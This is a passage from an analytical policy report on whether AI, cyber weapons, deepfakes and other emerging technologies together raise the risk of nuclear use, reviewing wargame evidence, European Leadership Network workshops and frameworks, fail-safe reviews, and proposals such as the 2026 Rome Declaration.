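Combining AI that helps to locate targets, hypersonic missiles with low-yield nuclear warheads, and cyber and anti-satellite weapons that disrupt defences could tempt a leader to strike early, before anyone has used a nuclear weapon. The same combination could also let a leader respond to an enemy's nuclear attack in what Durkalec and colleagues call a more tailored and less escalatory way, although that response would still be a nuclear strike.

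The available tools also change during a war. A cyber weapon usually depends on a weakness that the victim will try to repair after the first attack. Enemy fire destroys satellites and drones, and missile stocks run down.

These losses could make the later decisions more dangerous, because leaders might have poor information and might already have used up the conventional missiles and cyber weapons that offered an alternative. Durkalec and colleagues warn that a state which cannot replace such weapons may see few alternatives to full-scale nuclear use. But the same losses make a disarming attack harder, so attrition does not always make escalation more likely.

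It is therefore too simple to claim that new technology raises nuclear risk, because the effect depends on who has the technology, when in the conflict they would use it, and what they would do without it. For example, an AI system that finds missile launchers might give its owner a reason to attack on the first day of a war, but on the tenth day it might allow a much smaller nuclear reply than would otherwise be possible.

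A plus and a minus in the same box mean that there is a plausible mechanism in each direction, but one may be ten times as likely as the other, so the good and bad effects do not necessarily cancel out. Governments have reason to give more attention to the mechanisms that lead towards use, even where they are less likely, because a leader who wrongly holds back can often reconsider the next day, while a nuclear strike cannot be undone.

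### Can the framework predict anything?

The table allows both outcomes in every box, so no war could contradict it. Durkalec and colleagues want to illustrate risks and rewards, and they accept that no such analysis can fully anticipate how these technologies will affect a decision. Roberts had found similar conflicts throughout the earlier literature, thought the lack of data might make them hard to settle, and suggested testing competing hypotheses in war games.

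The most important opposing predictions about first use are that leaders who fear losing control of their nuclear weapons will use them early, and that leaders who are unsure whether the weapons will work will hold back. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame that bears on both.

The game had 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. The organisers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons for a time. They told some teams that the rival had such a weapon against them. In the first scenario the rival seized a disputed region. In the second it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

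| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon, no weakness of its own | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and a weakness of its own | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

The results favour the second prediction. Teams that had only a weakness never used nuclear weapons, and many of their players said the weakness had made them more cautious. Teams with a cyber weapon were more dangerous. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned attacks on the rival's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included the cyber weapon. Almost a third of the teams that had not received the weapon included one in their plans anyway.

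Some vulnerable teams gave lower-ranking commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the rival attacked only its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). These measures relieve the pressure to strike first, but they would make accidental or inadvertent nuclear use more likely.

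The game is useful evidence about how people reason, but it can't be used to estimate probabilities in a real war. If the four groups were of similar size, 21% represents only about six teams. The rival never responded to the teams' moves, and the players included students as well as experienced officials. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful so that, if it made little difference in the game, they could be sure a weaker one would hardly matter either.

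A framework can make predictions once someone specifies the conditions under which each effect occurs. Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the study of the war game, attempts this in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* by looking at how states build their networks:

| | A few large hubs with few links | Many small hubs with many links |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared by nuclear and conventional forces** | Highest risk of inadvertent use | Highest risk of accidental use |
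| **Nuclear forces only** | Highest risk of deliberate use | Most resistant to cyber attack, but slowest and most expensive |

She reasons that deliberate nuclear use could occur because an attacker who can disable a few central hubs may feel confident enough to strike first. Keeping nuclear and conventional networks separate adds to this confidence, because the attacker knows which one it is hitting. Separation therefore offers much less protection if the nuclear network still depends on a few hubs.

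The war game fits this prediction. Only the teams that had a cyber weapon able to stop all nuclear launches used nuclear weapons, and such a cyber weapon would be likely only against a highly centralised network. But Schneider already knew that result when she proposed the theory. A fairer test would give teams differently built networks and see whether their decisions changed as she expects.

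## What evidence is there that the combination raises the risk?

Nobody has yet measured whether several technologies together make nuclear use more likely than the same technologies would separately. The ELN relies mostly on expert discussions and, since 2024, on a computer simulation of a crisis. The best experiment in this field, a war game run by Schneider and colleagues, varied only cyber weapons. There have been several false alarms and a large war in which both sides have used most of the technologies, but people can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from this history.

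### How the ELN consulted experts

The pilot workshop took place on Zoom on 15 January 2021. Kubiak and colleagues name nine decision-makers who took part, including Curtis Scaparrotti, a former commander of NATO's forces in Europe, Giampaolo Di Paola, a former Italian defence minister, and Franklin Miller, who worked on nuclear policy in George W. Bush's White House. Only one of the nine, Andrey Kortunov, was Russian. The European Leadership Network's project page gives a figure of 20 practitioners and mentions NATO secretaries general, but no secretary general appears on the published list.

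The organisers asked participants to imagine they were in the nuclear decision group of a Western democracy attacked by an autocratic nuclear power. The Oracle Partnership, a forecasting company, then supplied the technological setting, and the group discussed which combinations of technologies might lead to a wrong or late decision.

Oracle built that setting by searching patent databases and the web for products that companies had launched, advertised or begun to develop in the previous five years. Patents are a better guide to where inventors are putting their effort than to what armed forces will use, because governments keep many military inventions secret. Advertisements tend to exaggerate a product's merits. Oracle could not learn from either source how a drone swarm would affect a missile-warning network, so its analysts had to work out the "likely or possible interactions" themselves.

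In September 2021 the ELN and its partners held a similar workshop for younger experts. The ELN's summary lists 12 risks and nine ways to reduce them, but does not rank the risks by likelihood. It includes some unusual points, for example that people may not realise whether they are in or out of the decision loop, and that governments should not assume everybody wants to reduce risks. The Heinrich Boell Foundation, which helped pay for the workshop, also noted that new technologies could make nuclear decisions easier.

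Bianco and Paul drew on the London workshop of November 2023 for their framework. The project's literature survey covered only English-language sources. The ELN said it was preparing a similar study of Russian and Chinese writing, which would be valuable because the ELN's argument depends on how leaders in Moscow and Beijing would interpret events.

Workshops like these can establish that a sequence of events is plausible. Someone with Miller's experience would probably notice if a scenario left out an existing safeguard or included an option that no president has. But no participant has been through a nuclear war, or even a crisis involving all these technologies, so they cannot judge from experience how likely the sequence is.

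The 2021 workshop also had no comparison group that discussed the same crisis with only one new technology or none. The ELN claims on its project page that the workshop "validated assumptions" that technological complexity will create uncertainty and compress decision time. This claim is too strong because Oracle had written uncertainty and haste into the scenario, so the participants were almost certain to find them. Kubiak and colleagues more modestly describe their aim as identifying questions and research priorities.

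The later workshops add less support than independent ones would, because the same organisation ran them and recruited some participants from its own networks. If the organisers share a mistaken assumption, it may recur in each workshop.

### The digital twin

A digital twin is a computer model of a real machine, such as a jet engine, that uses data from sensors on the machine. Engineers try out changes on the model first to avoid risking the machine. In April 2025 Pogrebna and colleagues proposed that nuclear-armed states use a similar model for nuclear decisions and update it continuously with real data.

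The ELN and the AI and Cyber Futures Institute, an Australian research centre, had tested a prototype with experts between October 2024 and February 2025. It covered three of the project's six technologies: offensive cyber capabilities, AI and deepfakes. Pogrebna and colleagues describe it as a baseline model at a low level of technical readiness. The full version would have five parts:

- Data: the model takes in political intelligence, AI analysis of escalation and records of past crises.
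- NC3: it simulates cyber intrusions, false information and attacks on encryption, to find out which parts of the command system fail.
- Decisions: it examines how bias, outside pressure and mistaken ideas about the adversary affect leaders.
- Learning: officials try out different responses and adjust their policies as the world changes.
- Oversight: safeguards keep the model accountable and stop governments from using it to plan attacks.

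Digital twins would produce a set of possible escalation paths and weak points, rather than a probability of nuclear war. Pogrebna and colleagues accept that the twins cannot predict the future.

The European Leadership Network describes how the technologies might interact, for example when a hacker feeds misleading data to an AI warning system. But it publishes no equations or rules for these interactions, and the choice of rules could determine the result.

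Suppose a modeller assumes that a simulated crisis has a 5% chance of ending in nuclear use, and that a cyber intrusion and a deepfake each add 5 percentage points. If the two do not interact, the chance with both is 15%. If the modeller adds 10 points for their interaction, it is 25%. The combination now raises the risk by more than the two separate increases added together, but only because the modeller assumed it would. Running the simulation a thousand times would not show whether that assumption is correct.

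Testing the model would require comparing it with real decisions. Pogrebna and colleagues suggest replaying the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, changing one factor at a time, but they report no such replays. All three cases ended without nuclear use, so a model that always predicted restraint would get every outcome right. A more informative test would check whether the model reproduced the steps along the way, such as which warnings the officers doubted and how long they took to decide.

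The reported findings from the prototype concern how useful the tool is. Pogrebna and colleagues conclude that one of its most valuable applications is modelling how crises escalate. They do not report that cyber attacks, AI and deepfakes together made escalation more likely in the tests, so the brief is mainly a proposal for producing such evidence.

Pogrebna and colleagues say evidence is scarce because nuclear crises are rare and scholars disagree about which events to count and how to compare them. They also warn that a government could simulate its adversary under biased assumptions and use the results to justify a pre-emptive attack. A model with undisclosed rules would make this abuse easier.

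### The second version, with three rounds

Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop at which members of an ELN network for younger leaders used a prototype twin. They included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Each group went through the same crisis three times:

| Round | What the groups faced |
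|---|---|
| 1 | Diplomatic options, intelligence updates and group discussion, with no disruptive technologies |
| 2 | The same crisis, with AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption |
| 3 | The same as round 2, with warnings about points where bias could affect the decision |

The crisis was fixed in advance, so this prototype was closer to a computer-assisted war game than to a digital twin that follows a real system. But its second round combined several technologies, so it still seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing the ELN's argument on human players.

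However, the design cannot isolate the effect of combining the technologies. The organisers added them all at once, so a change in the second round could have come from the deepfakes alone. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so the players knew the crisis well by the third round, and practice might have improved their decisions as much as the warnings did. Pogrebna and Paul report what participants thought and said, but not how many groups escalated in each round, so readers cannot tell whether the second round was more dangerous than the first.

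The participants' comments about AI are more useful. They tended to accept its output only when it agreed with them. One said it "confirmed what we were already thinking". Clear graphs made the output look credible even when nobody understood how the system had produced it. Participants also thought that a low AI estimate of the chance of war could tempt leaders to take bigger risks.

Pogrebna and Paul identify seven human biases, including the illusion of control, worst-case thinking and the assumption that an adversary is always acting in bad faith. Several emerged in conversation before the simulation began. For instance, many participants already assumed that a conciliatory signal from the adversary would be a trick, so technology did not cause that suspicion, though it might strengthen it.

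### What Schneider's war games test

Jacquelyn Schneider told the Hoover Institution that a war game has human players, rules, consequences and some sort of immersive scenario. The ELN's 2021 workshops were discussions by comparison. Schneider's own game was also an experiment, because the organisers assigned the cyber weapons and weaknesses at random.

Schneider and colleagues ran the game in eleven settings, including the US Naval War College, Norway, Argentina, Thailand and online. Each team of four to six players divided up posts such as head of state and defence minister, and took about three hours to play the two scenarios. About 71% of the players were American, and 16% said they had nuclear expertise.

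Only teams with the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, and only in the more violent second scenario, where 9% of teams, or roughly nine or ten, did so. About half of all teams had the cyber weapon. If it had made no difference, the chance that all the nuclear users would be among those teams is about 1 in 500, the same as tossing nine heads in a row. The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, despite the small number of teams involved.

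Overconfidence seems to explain much of it. The organisers described each team's weapon and its rival's in almost identical words, with the same doubts about how long either would work. Yet players relied on their own weapon more than they feared their rival's. In the first scenario, teams that had both a weapon and a weakness used the weapon about half as often as teams with only a weapon. This caution disappeared in the second scenario, where 92% of teams with both a weapon and a weakness used the weapon, compared with 82% of teams with only a weapon.

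The game also provides some evidence against the "use it or lose it" pressure that Pogrebna and colleagues warn about. In the first scenario, around 60% of players on teams with only a weakness said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48% said so in the second.

The figures also allow a rough check on the stronger version of the ELN's claim, that combined effects exceed the sum of their parts. The weapon alone raised nuclear use from zero to 21% of teams, and the weakness alone left it at zero. If the effects simply added up, 21% of the teams with both would have used nuclear weapons, and if the stronger claim were right, the share would have been higher still. It was 11%. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the gap between 21% and 11% amounts to about three teams, and the weapon and the weakness both involve the same technology.

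The game did not test most of the ELN's argument. The organisers told teams plainly about the weakness, so nobody had to work out whether a warning was false or a video was fake. Players had hours to decide, not ten minutes. They also had no allies to consult, whereas a NATO government would have many.

One result of the game suggests how a combination could be dangerous. Some teams responded to a cyber weakness by planning to automate or delegate a nuclear launch, which would leave a real state more exposed to errors in its warning software. The cyber threat and the faulty software might each be manageable alone. The game provides evidence that people would make such plans, but it did not include a false alarm, so it could not show what would happen if one occurred.

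### What a better experiment would need

Other researchers have used similar methods. *Evidence of the unthinkable* describes an experimental war game about nuclear weapons with special effects, such as a low yield or an electromagnetic pulse. It quotes the British defence official Michael Quinlan, who pointed out that there is "no empirical data beyond 1945" on how events may unfold once nuclear weapons are used. *The influence of psychological factors in the search for strategic stability* argues from earlier research, without testing the claim, that new technologies, human biases and highly personal rule create more risk together than any of them does alone.

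No published experiment with human players appears to have varied two of the ELN's technologies both separately and together. The simplest version would need four groups of teams: one with neither technology, one with deepfakes, one with cyber attacks and one with both. The organisers could then calculate:

interaction = both − deepfakes only − cyber only + neither

A positive result would mean the two technologies together raised the risk of escalation by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose 10% of the teams with neither technology escalate, 20% of those with only one, and 50% of those with both. The interaction is then 50 − 20 − 20 + 10 = 20 percentage points, which is a large effect.

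Even this would be hard to detect. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, the number of teams needed in each group is about:

(2.8 ÷ 0.20)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 130

That makes 520 teams, or 2,600 people in teams of five. Schneider and colleagues took two years to gather 115 teams. Testing every combination of the six technologies would require 64 groups. The lack of proof therefore doesn't mean the ELN's researchers have been lazy, but they could start by giving different groups different technologies and publishing what each group decided.

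AI models could play such games far more cheaply. *AI Arms and Influence (2026)* reports on simulated nuclear crises in which AI models made the decisions. The models differed systematically, so the results might depend on which company's model an experimenter used. According to the paper, the method is promising only if researchers can establish where the models do and do not imitate human strategic reasoning. For now, such simulations might help researchers choose which combinations to test with human players.

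### False alarms

On 26 September 1983 Soviet warning satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the launch of five US missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles and partly because ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Pogrebna and colleagues wrongly attribute the incident to a radar error, but the radars were the independent check on the satellites.

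In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The alarm ended when the Russians saw that the rocket was not heading for their territory.

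Both incidents began with one misleading signal, and other information corrected the mistake. This supports the ELN's concern about combinations, since a cyber attack on the radar network in 1983 could have removed one of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm. But the incidents also show that older technology could produce a serious false alarm without AI or hackers, and that the people involved coped.

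The long record without a mistaken launch puts only a loose limit on the risk. Rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of a mistaken launch had been 10% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would have been 0.9^77, or about 3 in 10,000, so an average risk that high is hard to believe. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one would have been about 46%, so the record is compatible with a risk that most people would consider intolerable. For most of those years, few of the technologies that worry the ELN were in use.

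### The war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is more relevant, because both sides have combined the new technologies. About an hour before the invasion of February 2022, hackers disabled modems on a commercial satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. Western governments blamed Russia for the attack, which also cut the remote links to thousands of wind turbines in Germany, a NATO country. Three weeks later, hackers broke into a Ukrainian news site and posted a deepfake of President Zelensky telling his troops to surrender. The fake was crude, and Zelensky quickly denied it in a genuine video.

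Neither combination led to nuclear escalation, and nor did the attacks on Russia's warning radar and nuclear bombers. The optimistic reading is that leaders can cope with much more technological confusion than the ELN fears, and that they decide about nuclear weapons on other grounds. American officials' statements about the war fit this reading. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of Russian nuclear use in the autumn of 2022. Russian troops were retreating at the time, and officials in Washington worried that a battlefield defeat, rather than a hacked satellite or a fake video, would lead Russia to use nuclear weapons.

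On the pessimistic reading, the war has lacked the conditions that the ELN considers most dangerous, above all direct fighting between NATO and Russia. The satellite attack hit a commercial communications network, not a missile-warning system. The period is also short. Even if the risk of nuclear use had been 10% a year, there would have been a 60% chance of no nuclear use in the war's first four years and nine months.

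The optimists have the better case about ordinary military use. Cyber attacks, drones, jamming and deepfakes have occurred together for years, which should lower estimates of how readily the combination alone leads to nuclear war. The pessimists are right that the war offers little evidence about an attack on a nuclear power's warning and command systems during a direct conflict with another nuclear power. But their argument would be more convincing if they specified in advance what would count against it. For example, if Russia or the United States lost a warning satellite in a crisis, found an intruder in its command network on the same day and still kept its nuclear forces at their normal level of alert, that should reduce the ELN's concern.

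## What can each nuclear-armed state do on its own?

A government can look for weak points in its own systems without knowing how large the combined risk is and without a rival's consent, which matters while NATO and Russia have so little contact. Bianco and Paul wrote their Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework of July 2024 with this in mind. They also want negotiated agreements but expect those to take years or even decades, whereas any state could apply the framework immediately.

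### The GSA Framework

Bianco and Paul start with 15 risks that the six technologies create for nuclear decisions, and sort them into three levels:

| Level | Risks |
|---|---|
| Technological | Malfunction; cyber attacks; too little computing power |
| Operational | Automation bias and trust gaps; uncertain information; difficulty of attribution; overreliance; lack of training |
| Strategic | Loss of trust between states; leaders' poor understanding of the technologies; rivalry that leads to hasty deployment; proliferation through private companies; private control of key technologies; autonomy in nuclear command; poor awareness of the situation in a crisis |

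A drone or satellite with too little computing power may be unable to run its AI properly on the battlefield, and so report late or miss targets. Private control is a risk because a company gains some influence over a state's command system when that system relies on its technology.

A problem can also move from one level to another. Malware in a radar network is a technological risk. It becomes an operational risk when officers can no longer tell good data from bad, and a strategic risk if two governments stop believing each other as a result.

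The tables in the European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* (2024) match the risks with 41 safeguards, or guardrails, of four kinds:

- Assessments (6), such as testing systems in NC3 for weaknesses that hackers could exploit.
- Awareness and training (7), such as teaching operators to recognise the signs of a break-in.
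- Best practices (22), such as running backup systems in parallel, signing official videos digitally and not testing missiles against satellites.
- Pledges (6), such as a public promise to keep AI out of NC3 unless it is reliable, transparent and trustworthy.

Each guardrail comes with one or more open questions, which together form the self-assessment checklist.

Much of this is ordinary good management, and it would be alarming if any nuclear-armed state did not already encrypt its data and train its operators. Some of the pledges would demand more. Given Saltini's doubts about interpreting large AI models, a state that took the word "transparent" literally would have to keep most of them out of NC3. But the framework does not specify how strictly to read the word, so a state could interpret it loosely enough to admit almost anything.

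### A spoofed warning, step by step

An attacker could feed false data into a radar network so that it shows missiles that do not exist. Bianco and Paul class this as an operational risk, and the tables list it under a joint heading for uncertain information and difficulty of attribution. Operators may not notice the deception, or they may suspect deception when the threat is real and hesitate.

The tables list two safeguards. One is to protect data with encryption, digital signatures and access controls, so that an intruder cannot easily alter a radar report on its way to headquarters. The other is better detection and forensic work, including anomaly-detection software and records of where each piece of data came from. The matching questions include how well these tools identify spoofing and help investigators establish the origin, nature and intent of an attack.

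The framework doesn't include tests, so a government would have to devise its own. In a hypothetical test, a team secretly inserts 20 false missile tracks into a year's exercises. Officers recognise 18 as false, but they typically need 14 minutes and their president would have only ten. The safeguard would therefore fail in a real crisis. A government that relied on the questions under this heading could miss the problem, because they cover whether officers can detect false tracks but not how quickly.

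Digital signatures can show that a report came from a particular radar and that nobody changed it afterwards, but they cannot show that the radar detected a real missile, because the attacker may have deceived the radar with false signals. To find that out, officers need a separate sensor or a call to the other side. The tables recommend backup systems and tested direct lines between adversaries, but under the headings of malfunction and loss of trust. Officials who worked through the headings one at a time, perhaps in different departments, could easily miss that these measures are also needed alongside digital signatures.

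Bianco and Paul want states to have backups. Oddly for a framework about technologies acting together, none of their questions covers whether a backup shares a network, a supplier or training data with the system it would replace. In the earlier calculation, a shared weakness of this kind made joint failure about a thousand times more likely. A government could close the gap by also asking which single fault or intrusion would disable both the system and its backup.

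### Guardrails for some states, questions for others

Bianco and Paul want to discuss the framework's guardrails with the United States, Britain and France, which they hope will adopt them quickly. The checklist, the other part of the framework, is for less willing states, which could use it to audit themselves.

This is a realistic choice. The Russian authorities have declared the ELN "undesirable", so a Russian official can hardly propose that the defence ministry adopt an ELN document. But the official could copy the questions under another title, without naming the source.

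Russia would benefit from such an audit even if no one else knew about it, because false alarms are especially dangerous for a state that may launch on warning. If the audit showed that Russian satellite and radar data passed through the same software, engineers could separate them, and the president would have better grounds for believing or dismissing a warning. The audit would take money and officers' time, but its main drawback is that it would produce a list of weaknesses in Russia's nuclear command that foreign spies would want.

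Asking how robust a system is also invites reassuring answers, especially from officials who would otherwise have to report their own failures. Outside inspectors with the authority to run tests would get better answers, but it is hard to imagine the Russian parliament ordering an independent inquiry into the president's control of nuclear weapons.

A private audit using the checklist can reduce the chance of a mistake, but it cannot reassure other states, because they would not see the results. If Russia found and repaired a fault, it would be less likely to act on a false alarm, and NATO would be safer. But NATO's planners could not tell whether Russia had repaired a fault or had never looked for one, so they would have no reason to change their assumptions.

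Some of the guardrails can reassure other states because they are public. But a promise reassures most when keeping it means giving up a lot, and most of the six pledges would require a state to give up little. The exception is a pledge not to attack an adversary's NC3. Because much of NC3 also serves conventional forces, that pledge would restrict what a state could attack in a war, and few governments would accept the restriction without getting the same promise in return.

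### Fail-safe reviews

For both malfunctions and cyber attacks, the framework recommends that states conduct a fail-safe review. Engineers call a system "fail-safe" if it can break down without causing a catastrophe. According to *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), one of the term's first known uses in nuclear operations was in a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. The air force wanted to be able to launch its bombers on an alert, knowing that they would not continue to their targets without a specific order, so a bomber with a broken radio would not attack.

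A fail-safe review examines whether such safeguards still work. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews, and Congress ordered both. An independent commission conducted the first in 1990–92. It examined how well the command system prevented unauthorised use and whether forces would carry out an authorised order promptly and reliably. Berghofer finds evidence of at least one practical result: in the late 1990s the navy added coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines.

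The commission's two aims can conflict. Requiring a code to fire stops a disloyal crew, but it also stops a loyal crew that never receives the code. A rival may not welcome such a review, because it may make nuclear forces more dependable in war as well as safer in peace.

Congress ordered the second review in the defence act for 2022, citing new threats from cyber operations, information warfare and weapons in space. In *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, the State Department official Alexandra Bell (2024) said she expected the findings to guide spending and policy, and to support risk-reduction measures that the United States could take alone or with its rivals. The reviewers finished shortly before President Trump took office in January 2025, but little else is public. Berghofer reported that, as of October 2025, the new administration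 had said nothing about the review or about acting on its findings, and had probably not briefed Congress.

France and Britain probably have strong safeguards as well, but they differ in how much they publish. The French defence code describes a system of "government control", in which the people responsible for security are separate from those who would carry out a nuclear order. The government reports on it to parliament and last made a substantial update in 2024 in response to new threats to information systems. French officials regard the arrangements as specific to their arsenal and tend to avoid the term "fail-safe".

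Britain has no single document of this kind. A defence ministry group appears to monitor the deterrent for vulnerabilities, but the ministry reveals almost nothing about the group's work. Berghofer found only one recent mention of the subject in Parliament. In March 2023, Lord Browne, a member of the House of Lords who chairs the ELN, asked whether Britain planned a review like the American one.

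### Secrecy and reassurance

In February 2026 the ELN, the EASLG, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and China's Grandview Institution called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, possibly through internal fail-safe reviews. Their joint statement, *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (European Leadership Network, 2026), recommends such steps partly because they require no negotiation, treaty or verification.

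More than 70 people signed the statement. They include Mike Mullen, formerly the highest-ranking US officer; Amit Sharma, who used to command India's nuclear forces; Jehangir Karamat, a former head of Pakistan's army; and two Chinese specialists. The only signatory listed under Russia is an independent researcher, who is also listed under Greece. No former Russian general or minister signed, perhaps because Russians who take part in the ELN's work risk prosecution.

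An internal review is easy to start because no outsider has to verify it, but the lack of verification also makes it hard for others to trust. Publishing the findings would not solve this. A report that named the server that combines satellite and radar data would help an attacker, and one that only declared the weapons safe would not convince anyone who doubted it.

Berghofer thinks governments can say much more without revealing secrets, and cites France as proof. She would like France and Britain to describe their safeguards in papers for other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and Britain to tell its Parliament and public more. She argues that the British government will need public support for a long time because it plans to add air-launched nuclear weapons to its submarine-launched ones.

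A government could also publish facts about the review while keeping the findings secret. It could name the reviewers, state whether they had access to everything they asked for, and report how many of their recommendations it had accepted and when it would carry them out. Moscow could not check such statements from Washington, but American legislators with security clearance could, and their freedom to complain might give a rival some reassurance. The same disclosure from a state without independent legislators would be less reassuring.

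Berghofer concedes that Russia and China might not do the same. Part of her case still holds, because a government that must answer to parliament has a reason to maintain its safeguards whatever its rivals do. She also takes seriously the worry among some non-nuclear states that the nuclear powers will offer safer arsenals instead of smaller ones. She thinks states should pursue both.

### Exercises and the Firebreaks project

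Two years before the framework, Durkalec and colleagues had recommended four measures that a state could take whatever its adversaries did:

- Study the dangers as well as the benefits of the technologies at every stage of a war, for instance in war games that bring officials and outside experts together.
- Include the technologies in regular reviews of nuclear policy, and identify which combinations create unwanted risks, which reduce them and which could take the place of a nuclear strike.
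- Use different combinations in nuclear exercises.
- Make the essential parts of decision-making resilient, so that leaders can still gather information, consult allies and prevent unauthorised action.

These recommendations are less detailed than the framework but better suited to the problem, because Durkalec and colleagues tell governments to examine combinations as well as individual systems. The two documents would work well together. For example, a government could run the same warning exercise with a silent satellite, with a spoofed radar, with both, and with neither. If officers coped with each fault separately but not with both at once, the government would have found a danger that the checklist alone might not reveal.

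Such exercises could also supply some of the missing evidence. Unlike academic researchers, armed forces can use real officers and procedures, and can repeat an exercise every year. The results would almost certainly be secret, so they could improve one country's safeguards without settling the wider argument. It would be sensible to start with tabletop exercises, because a rival might mistake a large exercise with real forces for preparation to attack.

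The framework does rule out letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or select their targets on its own. For other uses, such as analysing warning data, it sets only general conditions like thorough testing. The Firebreaks project, run by the Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the ELN, is meant to produce more specific advice. On the project's page, the ELN calls existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot", which seems to apply to its own framework too. The ELN blames the novelty of military AI and the secrecy of nuclear operations.

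The partners plan to draw up a list of specific policies for the United States and test them, partly through tabletop exercises. With the ELN's help, they will then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there. The project page does not yet list any results. Starting with the United States makes sense because more is public about its nuclear command than about most others. But policies designed around American institutions may not suit Russia or China, so the second phase will matter more for the ELN's purposes.

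### Who has taken up these proposals?

The United States responded politely to the framework. At its launch in Geneva on 25 July 2024, Bell thanked the ELN and the German Foreign Office, and said she looked forward to reviewing the report in more detail and considering how its tools might help. She did not promise to adopt any of it, and the administration she worked for left office six months later. No nuclear-armed state appears to have announced that it uses the framework.

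A pledge has to be public, so if no government has announced one in response to the framework, none has made one. But a government could have worked through the entire checklist without telling anyone, as Bianco and Paul intended.

The nuclear powers have made promises that resemble the framework's pledge to keep nuclear decisions under human control. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) records such statements by the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) and by India and Pakistan. The United States repeated its commitment in May 2026, and Russia told other NPT members that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. These promises can't be credited to the framework, because the United States, Britain and France made theirs in 2022. According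 to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers have not agreed what human control requires and are not discussing how to put it into practice.

Fail-safe reviews have attracted more interest, though mostly from states and organisations without nuclear weapons. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states that promotes disarmament, called in 2025 for the nuclear-weapon states to conduct them regularly. The European Leadership Network (ELN) and its Asia-Pacific counterpart have held workshops with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain, according to the ELN's *From Risk to Reduction*. But in April 2025 Pogrebna and colleagues noted that none of the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states had followed the American example. One obstacle, Berghofer points out, is that "fail-safe" is difficult to translate into Russian or Chinese. Berghofer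 suggests that the five states begin by compiling a glossary.

The networks' statement of February 2026 was more ambitious, urging the five to consider jointly endorsing fail-safe measures in connection with the NPT Review Conference, which began in New York that April. The conference ended on 22 May, the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report no joint endorsement of fail-safe measures.

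The main dispute was over Iran, not nuclear safeguards. But the five nuclear-weapon states worked together at the conference to remove passages that would have committed them to specific steps to reduce their arsenals and the importance of nuclear weapons. The final draft contained only a general call for dialogue to reduce strategic risks. It also left out language on AI in nuclear command and control, which Russia alone had opposed in earlier drafts, according to InDepthNews. The day before the conference ended, the United States, Britain and France urged all five to hold talks on strategic stability and adopt "concrete risk reduction measures", but Flatoff and Kimball do not mention fail-safe reviews among those measures. NPT members will not hold their next preparatory meeting until 2028, or their next review conference until 2031.

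## What could NATO and Russia do together?

A government that has repaired its own warning system still cannot tell why the other side's bombers have taken off unless it asks or is told beforehand. Most of the joint measures in ELN publications are ways for NATO and Russia to ask each other about military activity or give notice of it. Many of these measures date from the Cold War, and the publications propose adapting them to AI, cyber attacks and drones.

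### The Rome Declaration and Gryazin's proposals

In July 2026 more than 200 people met for three days at the Pope's summer retreat near Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war. They included Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as Clarke reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). Their Rome Declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide, move away from launching on warning and prevent cyber operations against NC3.

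Negotiators would have trouble agreeing on what counts as "reckless", since every government considers its own use of AI careful. The declaration says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch, but doesn't specify which other uses the treaty would prohibit.

Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the ELN, responded on 27 July in a European Leadership Network commentary. He thinks the treaty deserves serious consideration but would take a long time to negotiate. States can count and eliminate nuclear weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that armed forces already use for intelligence, planning and cyber operations. In the meantime, he wants governments to adopt measures that give leaders more time in a crisis:

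- Test hotlines regularly, create them where none exist, and agree how to use them for AI incidents and cyber disruption.
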